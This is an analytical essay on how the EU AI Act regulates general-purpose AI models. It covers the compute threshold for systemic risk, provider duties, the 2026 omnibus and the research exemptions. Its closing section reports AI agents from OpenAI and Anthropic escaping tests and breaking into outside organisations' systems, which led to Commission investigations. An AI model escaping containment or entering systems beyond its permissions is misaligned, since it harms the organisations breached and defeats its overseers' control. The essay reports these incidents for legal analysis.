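The Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, according to European Sources Online, when ChatGPT had been available for more than six months. It wanted to regulate "foundation models" directly, meaning models trained on broad data that people could adapt to many tasks. Developers would have to reduce foreseeable risks, check their data and register their models, regardless of how the models were used. That November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for such models and asked for codes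 of conduct instead. The Council and the Parliament reached a compromise on 9 December 2023, and the Act came into force the following August. The first draft had not included general-purpose models, and Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, connects their inclusion with the rapid spread of generative AI.

### Duties for models without a purpose

The negotiators kept intended purpose as the test for finished systems and added a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models. *General-purpose AI models*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the legal definition. Such a model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model generally counts if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it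 can generate language, pictures or video. AlphaZero would not count however long it trained, because it only plays board games.

Since August 2025, every provider of such a model has had to do four things, with some relief for models that anyone may freely download and modify:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give information to companies that build products on the model
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
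- publish a summary of the content used in training

The Act still requires the provider of a general model to document the tasks that the model is meant to perform. But the provider can list "writing, programming and answering questions", and nobody has to test the model against that list.

The Act places further duties on providers of the most capable models because it treats these models as a systemic risk, meaning they could do harm on a very large scale. Providers must evaluate the models, including by attacking them as a hostile user would. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and tampering. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the harms the Commission has in mind, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss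 of control. Regulators therefore name the harms to test for, much as OpenAI did when it tested whether GPT-6 Astra could break into well-protected computers. This doesn't require anyone to specify what the model will be used for.

### Counting operations

To decide which models belong in this group, the negotiators chose a number. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, counted as single steps of arithmetic such as one addition or one multiplication. Engineers usually estimate this for a language model as

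*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. For each token, every parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations, which makes six. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

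operations, or 3.6 times the threshold. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10²³ operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold.

A provider can do this calculation before training begins, and it must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a provider may contest the presumption by showing that the model's actual capabilities do not present a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

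Critics rightly object that computing is a poor stand-in for risk, since it can overstate or understate the danger. More computing lowers a model's average error, but average error does not show whether the model will help someone make a poison. Training methods also improve. If engineers learn to produce an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing, the model in the example will need only 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, and the presumption will no longer apply even though the model is just as dangerous. The count also leaves out whatever customers add after release. The European Commission accepts in its questions and answers, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), that models below the threshold may pose systemic risks through their reach or through "scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools and act as an agent.

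Developers can complain that the threshold catches a model merely because it was expensive to train. Only a handful of companies trained models above it in 2024, but as computing gets cheaper, more companies will exceed it with models that are no longer among the most advanced. Contesting the presumption takes time and lawyers, which a small company may not have.

The threshold can be defended as only a way to choose which models to examine more closely. Officials need some way to choose models before examining them, and a provider can count operations months before anyone can test the finished model. The Act's preamble describes the threshold as an initial one, to be adjusted as technology changes and supplemented with tests of ability. The Commission has the power to change it, but in the text of July 2026 it is still 10²⁵ operations. The threshold was a sensible first filter, but it will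 get worse every year that it stays the same.

### Uses that the provider did not name

Another objection is that general models escape the scrutiny that a named use would bring. Once the high-risk rules apply, a company that sells a program for sorting job applications will have to check, for example, whether its training data would lead the program to mark women down. A company that sells a general chatbot will not have to check that, even if a thousand employers use the chatbot to sort applications.

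The Act partly addresses this problem. An employer that gives a general system a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. This is logical, since the employer chose the use. But the employer is also the party least able to carry out those duties because, like the hospital that wants summaries of patients' notes, it has never seen the training data. The chatbot's maker must normally cooperate and hand over information, unless it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A careful company will include such a statement, so a narrower version of the Council's 2022 exception remains.

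In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, amended the Act to postpone the high-risk rules. They had been due to apply in August 2026, but will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices, mainly because the technical standards for compliance were late. The omnibus did not delay the rules for general-purpose models, as The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) points out. So in December 2026 companies must follow the rules for models without an intended purpose, while most of the detailed rules for systems with one do not yet apply.

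The omnibus also contains a third approach to unspecified uses. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or that produce child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban by selling a system for this purpose, or by selling one for any other purpose if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken adequate precautions. The maker of a general image generator therefore can't defend itself by saying it intended the system for other uses. This closes the gap for one kind of harm without requiring anyone to list the legitimate uses. But legislators can do this only for harms they already know about, and they added this ban after "nudification" apps had spread widely.

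### What the Act leaves to researchers

The Act has two exemptions for research, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya quotes. One covers systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. A university could train a model to predict crystal structures and let its own chemists use it for years without coming under the Act. The other covers any research, testing or development before a system or model goes on the market, including work done for profit. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that researchers use before release. According to the preamble, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the exemptions are meant to support innovation and respect the freedom of science.

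The Act therefore does not require a use to be specified before research begins. Had it existed in 2015, OpenAI could have worked on robots, games and language for years with no duties under it until it opened GPT-3 to outside programmers in 2020. Safe Superintelligence, which has nothing on sale, is in much the same position today. A company takes on duties when it supplies a model to others, and heavier ones if the model is capable enough. The Act is thus close to the position of the mildest critics of AGI, who object only to deployment, and even at deployment it doesn't require the provider of a general model to say much about what the model is for.

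The exemption rests on the assumption that research stays in the laboratory. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude entered the systems of three outside organisations during its own tests. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July. On 2 August the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover. In October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the companies had already handed over some documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

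Lawyers quoted by Constantin think the research exemption puts such tests out of the AI Office's reach. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, similarly warned in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* that the gap leaves Europeans unprotected. The Commission disagrees. One of its officials, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they take effect if a model gets out and affects the EU market.

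The wording partly supports each side. The exemption covers "any" testing before release, which is hard to read narrowly. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which would include an agent operating inside another company's computers. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended the agent to enter those computers. The Commission has a better argument in the duties for the most capable models, which cover risks from a model's development as well as its sale. The exemption also ends at release, so it would not protect a test of a model already on the market.

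Benifei doubts that the AI Office, with about 125 staff, has enough people to enforce the Act, but it has at least begun. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, and that it could treat the break-ins as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the courts accept that reasoning, a company with very large models will still be able to start research without naming a use, but it will have to show that it can keep the research contained.
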